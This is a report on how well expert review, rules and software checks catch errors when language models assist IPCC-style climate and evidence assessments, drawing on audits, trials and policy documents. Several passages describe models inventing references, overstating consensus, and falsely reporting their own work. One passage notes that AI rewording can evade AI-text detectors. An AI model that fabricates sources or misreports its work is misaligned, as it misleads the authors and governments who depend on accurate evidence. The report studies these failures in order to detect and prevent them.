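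## Whether expert checking catches the failures

An assessment panel's main protection against these failures is expert review before governments rely on the text. Each failure needs a different check. A catalogue search can confirm that a reference exists, but confirming that it supports the sentence requires reading the source, and finding missed studies requires repeating the literature search. It usually takes a specialist to notice that a draft presents a dispute as a consensus or a tentative result as a firm one. Even with many specialists, the IPCC published a serious error in 2007, long before language models could have helped write its reports.

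### The Himalayan glacier error

In the Fourth Assessment Report, Working Group II wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was very high if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The date had no sound basis. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, and MIT Technology Review (2010) traces the date in that report to a *New Scientist* news article. According to The Hindu, that 1999 article quoted a glaciologist as saying the glaciers would vanish within 40 years.

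The WWF report was a real document, so looking up the reference would not have exposed the error. Reading the report might not have either, because the weakness was in WWF's own source. A model that cites a review based on a poor source would create the same problem.

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, examined the case in 2010. According to The Hindu's account of its findings, six experts read the section in the first draft without criticizing it, but two reviewers raised problems with the second draft. David Saltz pointed out that the text had the glaciers disappearing by 2035 and also shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Hayley Fowler cited research showing that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors noted that they could not get hold of Fowler's references and would consider them for the final version,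 but they left the passage unchanged. The volume drew about 37,000 comments, which made these two easy to overlook.

India's government objected to a similar claim in the draft Summary for Policymakers and asked for a supporting reference. The authors deleted the claim from the summary, but the chapter's version remained. The Hindu concludes that the government's reviewers had read the 20-page summary but not the main report.

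The IPCC (2010) acknowledged "poorly substantiated estimates" and said that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Graham Cogley, a glaciologist quoted by MIT Technology Review, wanted reviewers to have ready access to every source. Georg Kaser, another glaciologist quoted in the article, said that one careful reading by any of the glaciologists who worked on the physical science volume would have caught the error, which was in a different volume.

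Carbon Brief reports that people later scanned the 938-page volume rigorously and found no other substantial error. This is good evidence that serious false statements were rare, but weaker evidence about omissions, because a critic can point to a wrong date much more easily than to a study that nobody cited. The authors had also written the text themselves, so the volume's record does not show how well the same review would handle a draft that started with more errors.

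### How long the checks would take

The Seventh Assessment Report has 664 authors and review editors. If it cites about 60,000 references, as the sixth did, the two simplest checks would take roughly this long:

| Check | Assumed time per reference | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | 5 minutes | 5,000 hours | about 7.5 hours |
| Does it support the claim? | 30 minutes | 30,000 hours | about 45 hours |

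A volunteer could spend a day looking up references, but reading the sources would take more than a working week, which is much more to ask. That estimate is probably too low, because a chapter may cite the same paper for several different claims.

A panel could check a random sample instead. If a share *r* of references is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

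A checker who samples 100 references has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad reference if 1 in 100 is bad, and just under a 10% chance if 1 in 1,000 is. At the rate the *Lancet* audit found in early 2026, about 1 in 6,900, the chance is 1.4%. These figures assume that the checker recognizes every bad reference in the sample. If the checker recognizes only four out of five, the 63% falls to 55%.

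Sampling is a poor way to look for fabricated references. If 1 in 1,000 references were fabricated, the panel would have to look up about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 250 hours. Sampling works much better for unsupported citations, which are common. At the 8% rate of major errors that researchers found in medical articles, a sample of 100 citations would contain about eight such errors, and reading the sources would take 50 hours. The panel could then estimate that the whole report had perhaps 4,800 bad citations, but it would still have to find the rest.

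Repeating a search takes more time. If a topic has 50,000 records and a person needs 30 seconds for each abstract, one screener would spend about 417 hours on it, and the usual two would spend 833 in total. No chapter team could do this for every section. Judging whether a draft has represented a dispute fairly, or chosen the right confidence level, depends on a specialist in the subject reading the relevant paragraph, which did not happen in the glacier case. The time this judgment takes is not proportional to the number of references.

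### Fabricated references that passed review

The best-documented case of expert reviewers missing fabricated references comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and listed 100 confirmed hallucinated citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. Nobody had planted the errors, and the reviewers did not know the errors would later be counted.

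One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", another listed John Doe and Jane Smith, and three had identifiers ending in "XXXX". A reviewer who read these entries would surely have objected, so reviewers most likely were not reading the reference lists.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) offers a different explanation. Ansari argues that invented citations get past reviewers because each one combines several types of failure. For example, an invented title might come with a working link to an unrelated paper, so that a reviewer who clicked on it would see a real article and move on. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 citations mainly as total inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details, and found features of more than one type in all 100. The explanation could be right, but the figure of 100% means little because the categories overlap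 so much. An invented reference almost always has an invented title that suits the field, which was enough to put it in two categories. Ansari also did all the classifying alone.

Giving one person the job of checking references could catch many fabrications if reviewers missed them because they did not look. If reviewers looked and were fooled, that person would have to compare every field of each reference with the real record. The IPCC's chapter scientists already check references, so a chapter's references should be more likely to be checked than a conference paper's, although nobody has measured how much more likely.

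At least one of the 100 references was to a real paper, but it left out two authors, added another and named the wrong conference. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2026), NeurIPS said authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference, which could explain such errors.

The case also cannot show what share of fabrications reviewers catch, because the scan covered only papers that they had accepted. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) has the same limitation. It identified about 300 papers with hallucinated references at language-processing conferences, but conferences release too little review material for a full comparison with rejected papers. Evidence from another conference, ICLR, is only slightly more informative. GPTZero found 50 hallucinated citations in papers still under review there, and Fortune reports that reviewers had already missed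 them. ICLR then hired GPTZero to check submissions.

### How reliable the audits are

GPTZero sells the tool it used for the scan, so it benefits when people worry about fabricated references. But it published every citation on its list with a reason, so others can check them. Other audits of similar papers have reached very different totals, mostly because they counted different things.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely hallucinated references. That is around five times the share GPTZero found, even though GPTZero counted papers with as few as one. *Phantom References* also counts references to real papers if the author list is substantially wrong, and it includes likely cases, whereas GPTZero listed only those its staff had confirmed.

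*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) audited 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI. Software could not match 939 of them (17.0%) to any known work, and İlter calls these "phantoms". But only 48 of the 939 (5.1%) looked like pure inventions, and a few of those may be real works that the databases do not list. Another 78.5% were mostly real papers whose details were scrambled when software extracted the text from a PDF. The remaining 16.4% had identifiers that did not work, some of them cut short by the same extraction problem.

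Those 48 are 0.9% of all the citations, a rate in line with other audits. İlter models how bad citations accumulate as surveys copy from earlier surveys and, using a rate of 17%, calculates that half of all citations would be unverifiable after 3.7 generations of copying. With 0.9%, the same formula gives about 77 generations. The paper's later title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reflects the same doubt about the method.

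Checking the software's results by hand makes a reference audit much more reliable. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) did this for computing education research and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants. It confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, most of them in the proceedings of one 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers contained them.

Explanations of where a fabrication came from need checking too. Ansari traces an invented reference in one NeurIPS paper to an earlier preprint with the same entry, and suggests that a language model had learned it from there. Both papers are about a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the same work, and the reference may have been carried over from its reference list.

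### Trials of people checking extracted data

Researchers have tested human checking most carefully in data extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods within six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each entry then judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

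| Result | Model plus human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of true items captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The checked version was therefore at least as good as the ordinary one, and it saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models were Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, so a current model might do better. The published margin of error, about 0.6 percentage points, matches a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent. Items from the same paper tend to go wrong together, so the real margin is probably wider and the small advantage less certain.

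The trial measured finished tables and had no planted errors, so it does not show how many of the model's mistakes the human checkers caught. *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (2025), a study of 107 trials in complementary medicine, gives a rough idea. Two models working alone were at least 95% accurate, and models with human help were at least 97% accurate. If the true figures were exactly 95% and 97%, people removed two of every five errors. Extraction took 14.7 minutes with a model and 86.9 minutes without. Some of that saving presumably came from reading less of each paper, which would also give the reviewer less chance to notice a flaw in the study itself.

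Omissions are the hardest mistakes for such a checker to see, because comparing each filled cell with the paper will catch a wrong number but not an outcome that the model never entered. Gartlehner and colleagues found that missed items were the most common error in both arms. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that models working on meta-analyses also left out key information, though what they extracted was usually right. Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%.

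People also miss many errors when they check each other's work. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 participants to extract data from published trials. The preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, reports that study-level error rates after double-checking were still 44.88% in one group and 39.54% in the other.

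The two trials used different units, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 9% error rate, though they look far worse. If a study has ten items and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of studies will contain at least one error. An assessment author should ask whether a product's advertised accuracy is measured per item or per study, since the same table can be 95% accurate by item and 60% accurate by study.

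*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomized trial that will directly compare AI assistance with the best human method.

### When experts defer to the machine

The people in those trials had the job of checking. An assessment author who uses a model has other work to do and may accept its answer without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. The best experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer and see whether doctors accept it.

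*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The trial was single-blind, which normally means participants do not know which group they are in.

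In a trial, doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If the whole loss came from those cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

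Experience helps experts catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
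|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers did not know that anyone had planted errors, and they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. An assessment author who has found a model reliable for a week is in a similar position, but also has months to reconsider and colleagues who may disagree. An author who suspects errors would probably find more of them, so the experiments measure ordinary vigilance better than deliberate checking.

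*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without it. (The factor of ten must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) A panel that banned all AI assistance would avoid the harm but also lose the benefit.

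The same review reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the machine's reasons does not reliably help. Assessment authors can look up a reference in minutes, so they have little excuse for not checking it. A confidence level is about the hardest thing in a chapter to verify, so authors may be least likely to challenge one when a model gives a persuasive explanation for it.

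Requiring people to approve a model's work does not ensure that they check it, because they can click through a checkpoint without reading. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review tool that will not continue until the researcher has approved each stage. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey recorded what these students, researchers and industry professionals said they would do, but did not test whether they could spot errors. It also did not compare their answers with the tool's accuracy, so some of them may have been right to trust the output.

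### Failures that nobody has tested

Researchers have studied human checking for some failures much more than for others. For several, the closest evidence concerns a different task.

| Failure | Check needed | Closest evidence on human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Look it up | At least 100 passed review at NeurIPS |
| Unsupported citation | Read the source | Trials of data extraction, none of prose |
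| Missing studies | Repeat the search | Error rates of human screeners |
| False consensus | Know the field's disputes | Corrections to one draft on the Atlantic circulation |
| Misplaced certainty | Weigh the evidence | The same draft |
| False report of the model's work | Compare it with the software's log | None |

No published experiment appears to have planted any of these failures in a draft assessment and counted how many the experts found. The two medical experiments planted errors in diagnoses and scans.

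Unsupported citations are probably the most important gap in expert checking, because they are common and slow to check. The extraction trials suggest that a person who opens the paper will correct some errors and leave others. They are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do with 200 pages of prose to read and a choice of which sources to open.

The glacier case gives a little reason to hope that reviewers will catch missing studies. Fowler had done some of the research that contradicted the chapter, and so noticed that the chapter left it out. Researchers are often good at spotting that their own papers have been overlooked, but they have to be among the reviewers. If a search tool tends to miss studies in French or from small institutes, and most reviewers come from large English-speaking ones, the reviewers could miss the same studies.

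The drafting trial on the Atlantic circulation is the only close study of how experts handle false consensus and misplaced certainty. The scientists corrected the assistant on both, but they were specialists in the subject and were also testing the tool. A chapter author covering an unfamiliar neighbouring subject might have accepted the assistant's wording. Nobody checked the final text for errors the group had missed, so the trial shows that experts can catch such failures but not how often they do.

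An expert has even less to go on when a model misreports its own work, because the chapter may contain nothing that contradicts it.

A trial could fill most of these gaps at modest cost. Researchers could plant two examples of each failure in a draft section, give it to authors with the normal deadline, and count how many they find. Telling half the authors that the draft contains errors would show how much a warning helps.

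### How researchers design and report their tests

Most of the figures a panel might use to decide how much checking a model needs come from studies that score the model against a human answer. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, June 2026) reviews 229 of these studies, covering 440 tests of tasks such as screening and extraction. The review included preprints and drew on nine databases, searched up to 1 December 2025.

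The studies averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully they reported what they did. They scored 0.30 on model details and 0.12 on protocol information, so readers often could not tell which version of a model the researchers had tested or what they had planned to measure. Lai and colleagues rated the studies' methods as low risk in 60.6% of their assessments. But in all but one of the tests (99.8%), the study did not report locking the test set before the researchers adjusted their prompts.

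Testing many prompts on the same papers and reporting only the best score can overstate that prompt's accuracy. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on the same 100 papers, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. Chance alone would make the scores vary by about 3.6 points either way. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92% on average, overstating its accuracy by about seven points. The overstatement would be smaller in practice because different prompts tend to get the same papers right or wrong. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of papers and reporting its score on another.

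Some teams may have used the safeguard without reporting it. About two-thirds of the claims in these studies were weakly worded, and although 47.5% of the tests came with a claim that the method was ready for practical use, nearly all of those claims had qualifications. Christian Cao, who led the otto-SR project, co-wrote the review, so the criticism comes partly from someone who builds these systems. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which describes a multi-year blinded evaluation, likewise says that large, robust tests against the standards needed for decisions remain limited.

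Training data can inflate scores in a similar way. Cochrane reviews are public, and a model trained on one may reproduce its conclusion without analyzing the studies. The model would then do worse on a new question, which is the only kind an assessment panel needs answered. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a model on reviews published after its training ended.

Mistakes in the reference standard can lower or raise a model's score. If 11% of the human answers are wrong, as in the human-only arm of the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, a perfect model would score 89% against them. But if the model and the human misread a confusing table in the same way, the model gets credit for an error.

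Their own reference standard shows how hard this is to avoid. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes it as "enhanced human data extraction", so the standard may have favoured the human arm. The two arms disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so the adjudicators must have accepted both versions of some items. The preprint concluded that a model "can improve accuracy", while the journal article says more cautiously that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

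Other studies have used less experienced people to produce the reference answers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight orthopaedic studies. For the reference answers, two medical students extracted the data and resolved their disagreements, and a trainee surgeon verified the result. This is normal practice in systematic reviews, but some of the models' apparent errors might be mistakes the students made.

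Averages can mislead too. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A model that rejects every record is 99% accurate but finds none of the relevant ones. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined whether studies of screening treat missing a relevant paper and keeping an irrelevant one as different errors. The difference matters for an assessment because a person can discard an irrelevant paper in seconds but may never learn of a missing one. An average can also make a tool look worse than it is. The checked tables in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues had errors in 9.0% of items, but major errors in only 2.5%.

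### Whether AI could check better than people

Much of the evidence above is about people failing, so a reasonable response is to let software do the checking, since its attention does not lapse after thousands of references. In screening, otto-SR kept far more of the relevant records than the researchers it was compared with. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends using models as a second opinion on human decisions, after models in the study flagged papers that people had wrongly rejected. The study did not measure how much this would improve reviews in general.

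The case for automated checking is strongest for fabricated references. Russinovich and colleagues checked the papers of one conference for about $0.04 each. If those papers averaged 50 references, checking a report with 60,000 references at the same rate would cost about $50, while checking them by hand would take 5,000 hours.

The software would raise false alarms, as İlter's audit shows, but people can sort those out. Suppose 60 of the 60,000 references are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the real ones. It would flag 57 fabrications and about 600 real works, and miss three fabrications. Fewer than one flag in ten would be right, but a person could look up all the flagged references in about 55 hours. Inexpensive software and a modest amount of human time would catch many more fabrications than checking a random sample.

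Automated citation checking depends on the software searching real databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* mentions CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker whose results show that commercial language models are poor at catching their own reference errors. A chatbot that invents references may therefore assure an author that they are real.

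It is less clear whether experts or models are better at catching unsupported citations. In tests of citation judges, models agreed with human-reviewed verdicts nearly as well as two people agreed with each other, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from two studies that used different material. Models can also read every source instead of a sample.

Models are less qualified to judge consensus and certainty, because their judgments of both have matched those of expert reviewers only moderately. If a model counts eight papers from one dataset as independent and so writes "studies consistently show," it may well approve that sentence when it checks the draft. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, so checking with another company's model would only partly help.

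How much a software checker helps depends on whether it misses the same kinds of errors that the drafting model makes, and on how people react to it. Suppose a careful author working alone catches 40% of errors, about the share suggested by the study of complementary medicine, and leaves 60%. Adding software that independently catches 80% would leave 12%. The author might then relax because the software has already checked the text, and catch only 10% of the errors it missed, which would leave 18%. But if the software shares the drafting model's weaknesses and catches only 20%, the same relaxed author would leave 72%, more than the 60% left without software.

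## Rules and technical checks, and which failures they reach

Panels can prevent some failures by limiting how authors use a model. The IPCC's most detailed limits apply to one report, the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, which is the first product of the seventh assessment cycle.

### What assessment bodies require

The leaders of the IPCC's three working groups and their support staff wrote a guidance note on AI use for the cities report. Skea and colleagues describe the October 2025 version. Under the note, authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver and should not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching, translating and organizing datasets if they document the use and verify the result. A seven-page table lists tools by task, from literature discovery to writing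 code, and colour-codes each use as permitted, permitted with caution or prohibited. Each chapter team must file an AI usage declaration, and support staff check all author submissions for AI use and plagiarism.

These rules would have barred the assistant in the Atlantic trial from drafting its sentence about "full scientific consensus". They do much less about missing evidence, because authors may still search with AI, and an author who receives a skewed set of papers can write a skewed paragraph unaided. The ban on summaries is also hard to separate from the permission to search, since many search tools display a machine-written summary beside each result. An author might rely on that summary without copying it or opening the paper.

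The declarations cover whole chapters. A chapter can cite more than 1,000 references, so a reviewer could not tell from a form declaring that the team searched with AI which findings depended on that search. Declaring AI use for each key finding would help reviewers more, but it would add paperwork for volunteers who already have too much.

UNEP set stricter conditions for the seventh Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7). Experts had to draft all text, research and graphics themselves, and could not put generated text in manuscripts. They needed UNEP's approval before using generative AI for anything else, and each publication had to disclose the use. Prior approval lets an organisation stop a bad use before it affects the text, but it scales poorly. If each of the 664 authors and review editors of the IPCC's next assessment asked to use three tools, someone would have to approve or reject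 nearly 2,000 requests.

WHO belongs to the UN system, whose principles for the ethical use of AI require, among other things, a defined purpose, safety, fairness and data protection. These principles are too general for a guideline panel to use in checking citations. In February 2026, Skea and colleagues reviewed AI practice in the IPCC and other relevant bodies. They described the UN principles and the GEO-7 rules, but no AI rules specific to WHO guideline panels or IPBES, though either body may have rules that they left out.

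A 2025 joint position statement from Cochrane and three other evidence-synthesis organisations allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it will not undermine the rigour or integrity of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI to make or suggest judgements. The statement supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations with separate advice for reviewers, tool developers, publishers and others.

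A tool can be acceptable under one approach but not the other. Using a program to draft summaries would break the cities rules even if it were more accurate than people, while Cochrane's position could allow it. The cities rules permit a search tool with poor recall if the author documents and verifies its use, but a Cochrane reviewer would struggle to justify using it.

Cochrane's condition relies on evidence that is often limited. Skea and colleagues cite a Wellcome Trust report that highlights a lack of rigorous evaluations of these tools. A review team can run its own pilot, but a small pilot provides only weak evidence. If a screening tool keeps all 60 relevant records in a pilot, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of records). At that rate, the tool could miss up to 100 studies on a topic with 2,000 relevant ones.

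### The IPCC's position in late 2026

The IPCC planned to develop broader guidance at its Workshop on Methods of Assessment. Its proposal (IPCC, 2025) tentatively scheduled the workshop for October 2025, but it took place from 10 to 12 February 2026. By then, the three main volumes' authors had held their first joint meeting, in December, and the cities authors had met in January.

The IPCC says the workshop's tasks included identifying any precautions or limits needed to keep new methods within its procedures. In their background paper for participants, Skea and colleagues asked how much human verification is feasible in the time authors have, how a team can avoid accepting AI output by default because there is too much of it, and whether anyone could reproduce in 2029 a finding that a model helped generate in 2026. They also asked when the whole IPCC should set mandatory standards and when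 author teams should decide for themselves.

The University of Reading, which hosted the event, reports that this workshop and a parallel one on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge produced recommendations for the IPCC, researchers and funders. The IPCC published the parallel workshop's report in June (IPCC, 2026). According to its preface, the report contains recommendations, not decisions, and they depend on acceptance by author teams, support staff, the elected scientific leadership or governments. It is unconfirmed whether the methods workshop's own report is out and what it recommends on AI. The methods workshop's proposals could still affect the cities report fairly quickly, because that report's leaders planned to adopt them as far as possible.

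Governments discussed AI at their March 2026 session in Bangkok, as one of 12 topics for a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines on using AI. Russia said authors should not treat it as an authoritative source, and Iraq supported introducing it because it could save a lot of time. A guideline that allowed AI for searching but not as a source could have satisfied all six countries.

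Governments disagreed about the review itself. India and Saudi Arabia opposed setting up a task group at that stage, although India wanted AI guidelines. The Panel agreed only to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate". But the IPCC's legal officer had advised that changes in practice or guidance could address AI without amending the procedures, so the dispute need not delay a common set of AI guidelines.

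Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa includes AI among the session's topics. The chair suspended that session after governments failed to agree on the dates of the main reports or the budget, and the resumed session in December dealt only with those two items, as Bomzan reports. The Panel does not appear to have adopted a common AI policy by early December 2026. Outside the cities report, author teams and support staff have been choosing their own methods within the IPCC's general procedures. Sessions to approve the cycle's reports begin in 2027, so some reports could reach governments before a common policy exists.

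### What the technical checks can establish

A rule can tell an author to verify a model's work, but someone still needs a way to do it.

**Reference lookup.** Software searches databases such as Crossref and PubMed for a record that matches the whole reference, not just its identifier. For journal articles, this takes little effort and catches most fabricated references.

Assessments also cite reports from governments, companies and research institutes, many of which have no database record. Skea and colleagues report that IPBES received 1,199 additional documents through an online call for its 2019 Global Assessment. If one in ten of a report's 60,000 references had no record, a database lookup would flag 6,000 real documents along with the fabricated ones. Checking those 6,000 at five minutes each would take 500 hours. If authors had to upload a copy of each such document when they cited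 it, staff could confirm in seconds that it exists.

**Passage links.** An author or model can link each claim to the exact passage meant to support it. Software then checks that the passage appears word for word in the stored source, and a person or a second model judges whether it supports the claim. The software check is reliable because it only compares text. Most problems arise in judging support, because a genuine quotation often fails to support the whole claim, as the test on American guidelines showed.

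The links would still save reviewers time. If a link cut the time per reference from half an hour to five minutes, the time needed to check 60,000 references would fall from 30,000 hours to 5,000, which is less than a day for each author and review editor. But the reviewer would see less of the paper. A passage reporting that maize yields fell may not show that the study uses the same government dataset as seven others, or that its authors express doubt about the result two pages later.

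A useful search log records the databases, queries, dates, number of results, any cut-off and the version of the model that screened the results. A reviewer can then see that a search stopped at 500 records, or that nobody searched in French.

Repeating an AI search is harder than repeating a database query. Skea and colleagues point out that providers change or withdraw models at short notice, and that reproducing a screening exercise requires a frozen model and a fixed version of the data. A panel can archive a model it is free to download, but usually not a commercial one. It can still keep the commercial model's decision on every record, so that others can inspect the search even if they cannot rerun it.

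A repeatable search can also miss the same studies every time. To estimate what share it misses, the team can list papers it already knows are relevant, design the query without using them, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its recall is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. That estimate is probably too high, because experts tend to know the prominent papers that search tools also find most easily. Adding some obscure or non-English papers to the list would make the test harder to pass.

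A model's own list of the records it could not find or read may be incomplete, so the software running the model should count them. Every record that enters a search should be marked as included, excluded for a stated reason, or unreadable. If 1,200 records go in and the model's output lists 90 as included, 1,050 as excluded and 40 as unreadable, 20 are missing, and the author can ask for them by name. The count cannot show whether the model read an excluded paper properly, but a log of the files it opened can at least reveal any paper it never opened.

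An author can ask the model for studies that contradict a draft finding, or run the same search twice with opposite wording. If "evidence that maize yields have fallen" returns 40 papers and "evidence that maize yields have not fallen" returns 12 others, the first search was not a fair sample. This check takes little effort and may turn up studies that a one-sided query ranked too low.

Prompting a model for dissenting evidence is much less useful for judging how strong the disagreement is than for finding it. The model may present two weak studies as a serious challenge because the author asked for one. Instructions can also backfire. Asking older models for accuracy made most of them overgeneralize more. There is too little evidence on dissent prompts in assessment work to say how many missing studies they recover.

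### AI-text detectors

The support staff for the cities report have to check submissions for AI use. Detection software estimates whether a model wrote a text, usually from patterns in the wording, and it can misjudge some groups of writers more often than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly classed about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the error rate fell to about 12%, so a writer could use AI to make these detectors less likely to flag a text.

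Those detectors are now old. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram, the best of several newer products, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. A panel would still need to test its chosen detector on technical prose by people who write English as a second language, because a low average error rate can hide a higher rate for some writers.

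Suppose support staff run the detector on 200 sections. Models wrote 20 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those. First-language writers wrote 90, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of theirs. Second-language writers wrote the remaining 90, and it wrongly flags 20% of theirs.

| Who wrote the sections | Sections | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20 | 18 |
| First-language writers | 90 | about 2 |
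| Second-language writers | 90 | 18 |

More than half the flags would be wrong, and nine in ten of those would fall on second-language writers. Staff could use a flag as a reason to ask the author how they produced the section, but not as proof that the author broke a rule.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would find only breaches of the drafting rule. It would miss a paragraph that a person wrote from a table a model had filled in wrongly, and it would flag a machine-written paragraph even if it was accurate. The table below compares detectors with the other checks, assuming that people follow up on what the software finds.

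| Failure | Reference lookup | Passage links | Search log and tally | Dissent prompts | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Catches most; false alarms on reports without a record | Catch it if the source file must be stored | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Unsupported citation | Misses | Catch many if someone reads the passage | Cannot test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
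| Missing studies | Cannot test | Cannot test | Shows limits and lost records; misses papers outside the search | Catch some | Cannot test |
| False consensus | Cannot test | Miss shared data unless the passage mentions it | Shows a one-sided query | Catch some; may create false balance | Cannot test |
| Misplaced certainty | Cannot test | Catch dropped qualifiers; miss overconfident sources | Cannot test | Catch some | Cannot test |
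| False report of the model's work | Cannot test | Cannot test | Catches many if software keeps the log | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Error inside a published review | Misses | Miss | Cannot test | May find a conflicting study | Cannot test |

The failure in the last row is the hardest for a panel to deal with, because the error happened before the panel's authors began work. They would have to open some of the studies behind each influential review, starting with those that a key finding depends on.

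### How far a panel should go

Writing about the use of language models to communicate IPCC reports, Al Khourdajie separates their "addressable" limitations from their "inherent" ones. The distinction is also useful for synthesis. Better software can stop a model from citing a paper that doesn't exist, so a ban on AI-suggested references might become unnecessary. But a better search tool would not solve the problem of deciding how much weight a field experiment deserves against a climate model.

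It is easy to mistake a temporary limitation for a lasting one. Skea and colleagues list as a lasting limit that a model trained on literature from before 2020 cannot meaningfully assess a phenomenon first observed in 2024. But an author can give the model papers from 2024 to read. The model may still assess them badly, and a panel would have to test that. If a rule wrongly assumes that a limit is permanent, it could stay in force long after the limit has gone. The IPCC last made major changes to its procedures in 2010–2011, which is a good reason to put detailed AI rules in a guidance note that staff can revise.

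In *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments*, Muccione and colleagues (2024) favour tools that developers build with experts. Experts can choose the documents, label examples and specify which mistakes matter most. For example, a general chatbot may treat "medium confidence" as ordinary wording and drop it, but developers could build a tool for the IPCC that always keeps the phrase. The IPCC could also use the same version of the tool throughout an assessment cycle.

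That takes money and time from people who have little of either. Skea and colleagues say that training a classifier may require thousands of labelled examples, though thousands of authors could then use it cheaply. The October session left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis", and governments have since agreed on a budget for 2027 only. Expert designers would not remove every bias, because a tool built on a collection chosen by people who mostly read English would have the same omissions as the collection.

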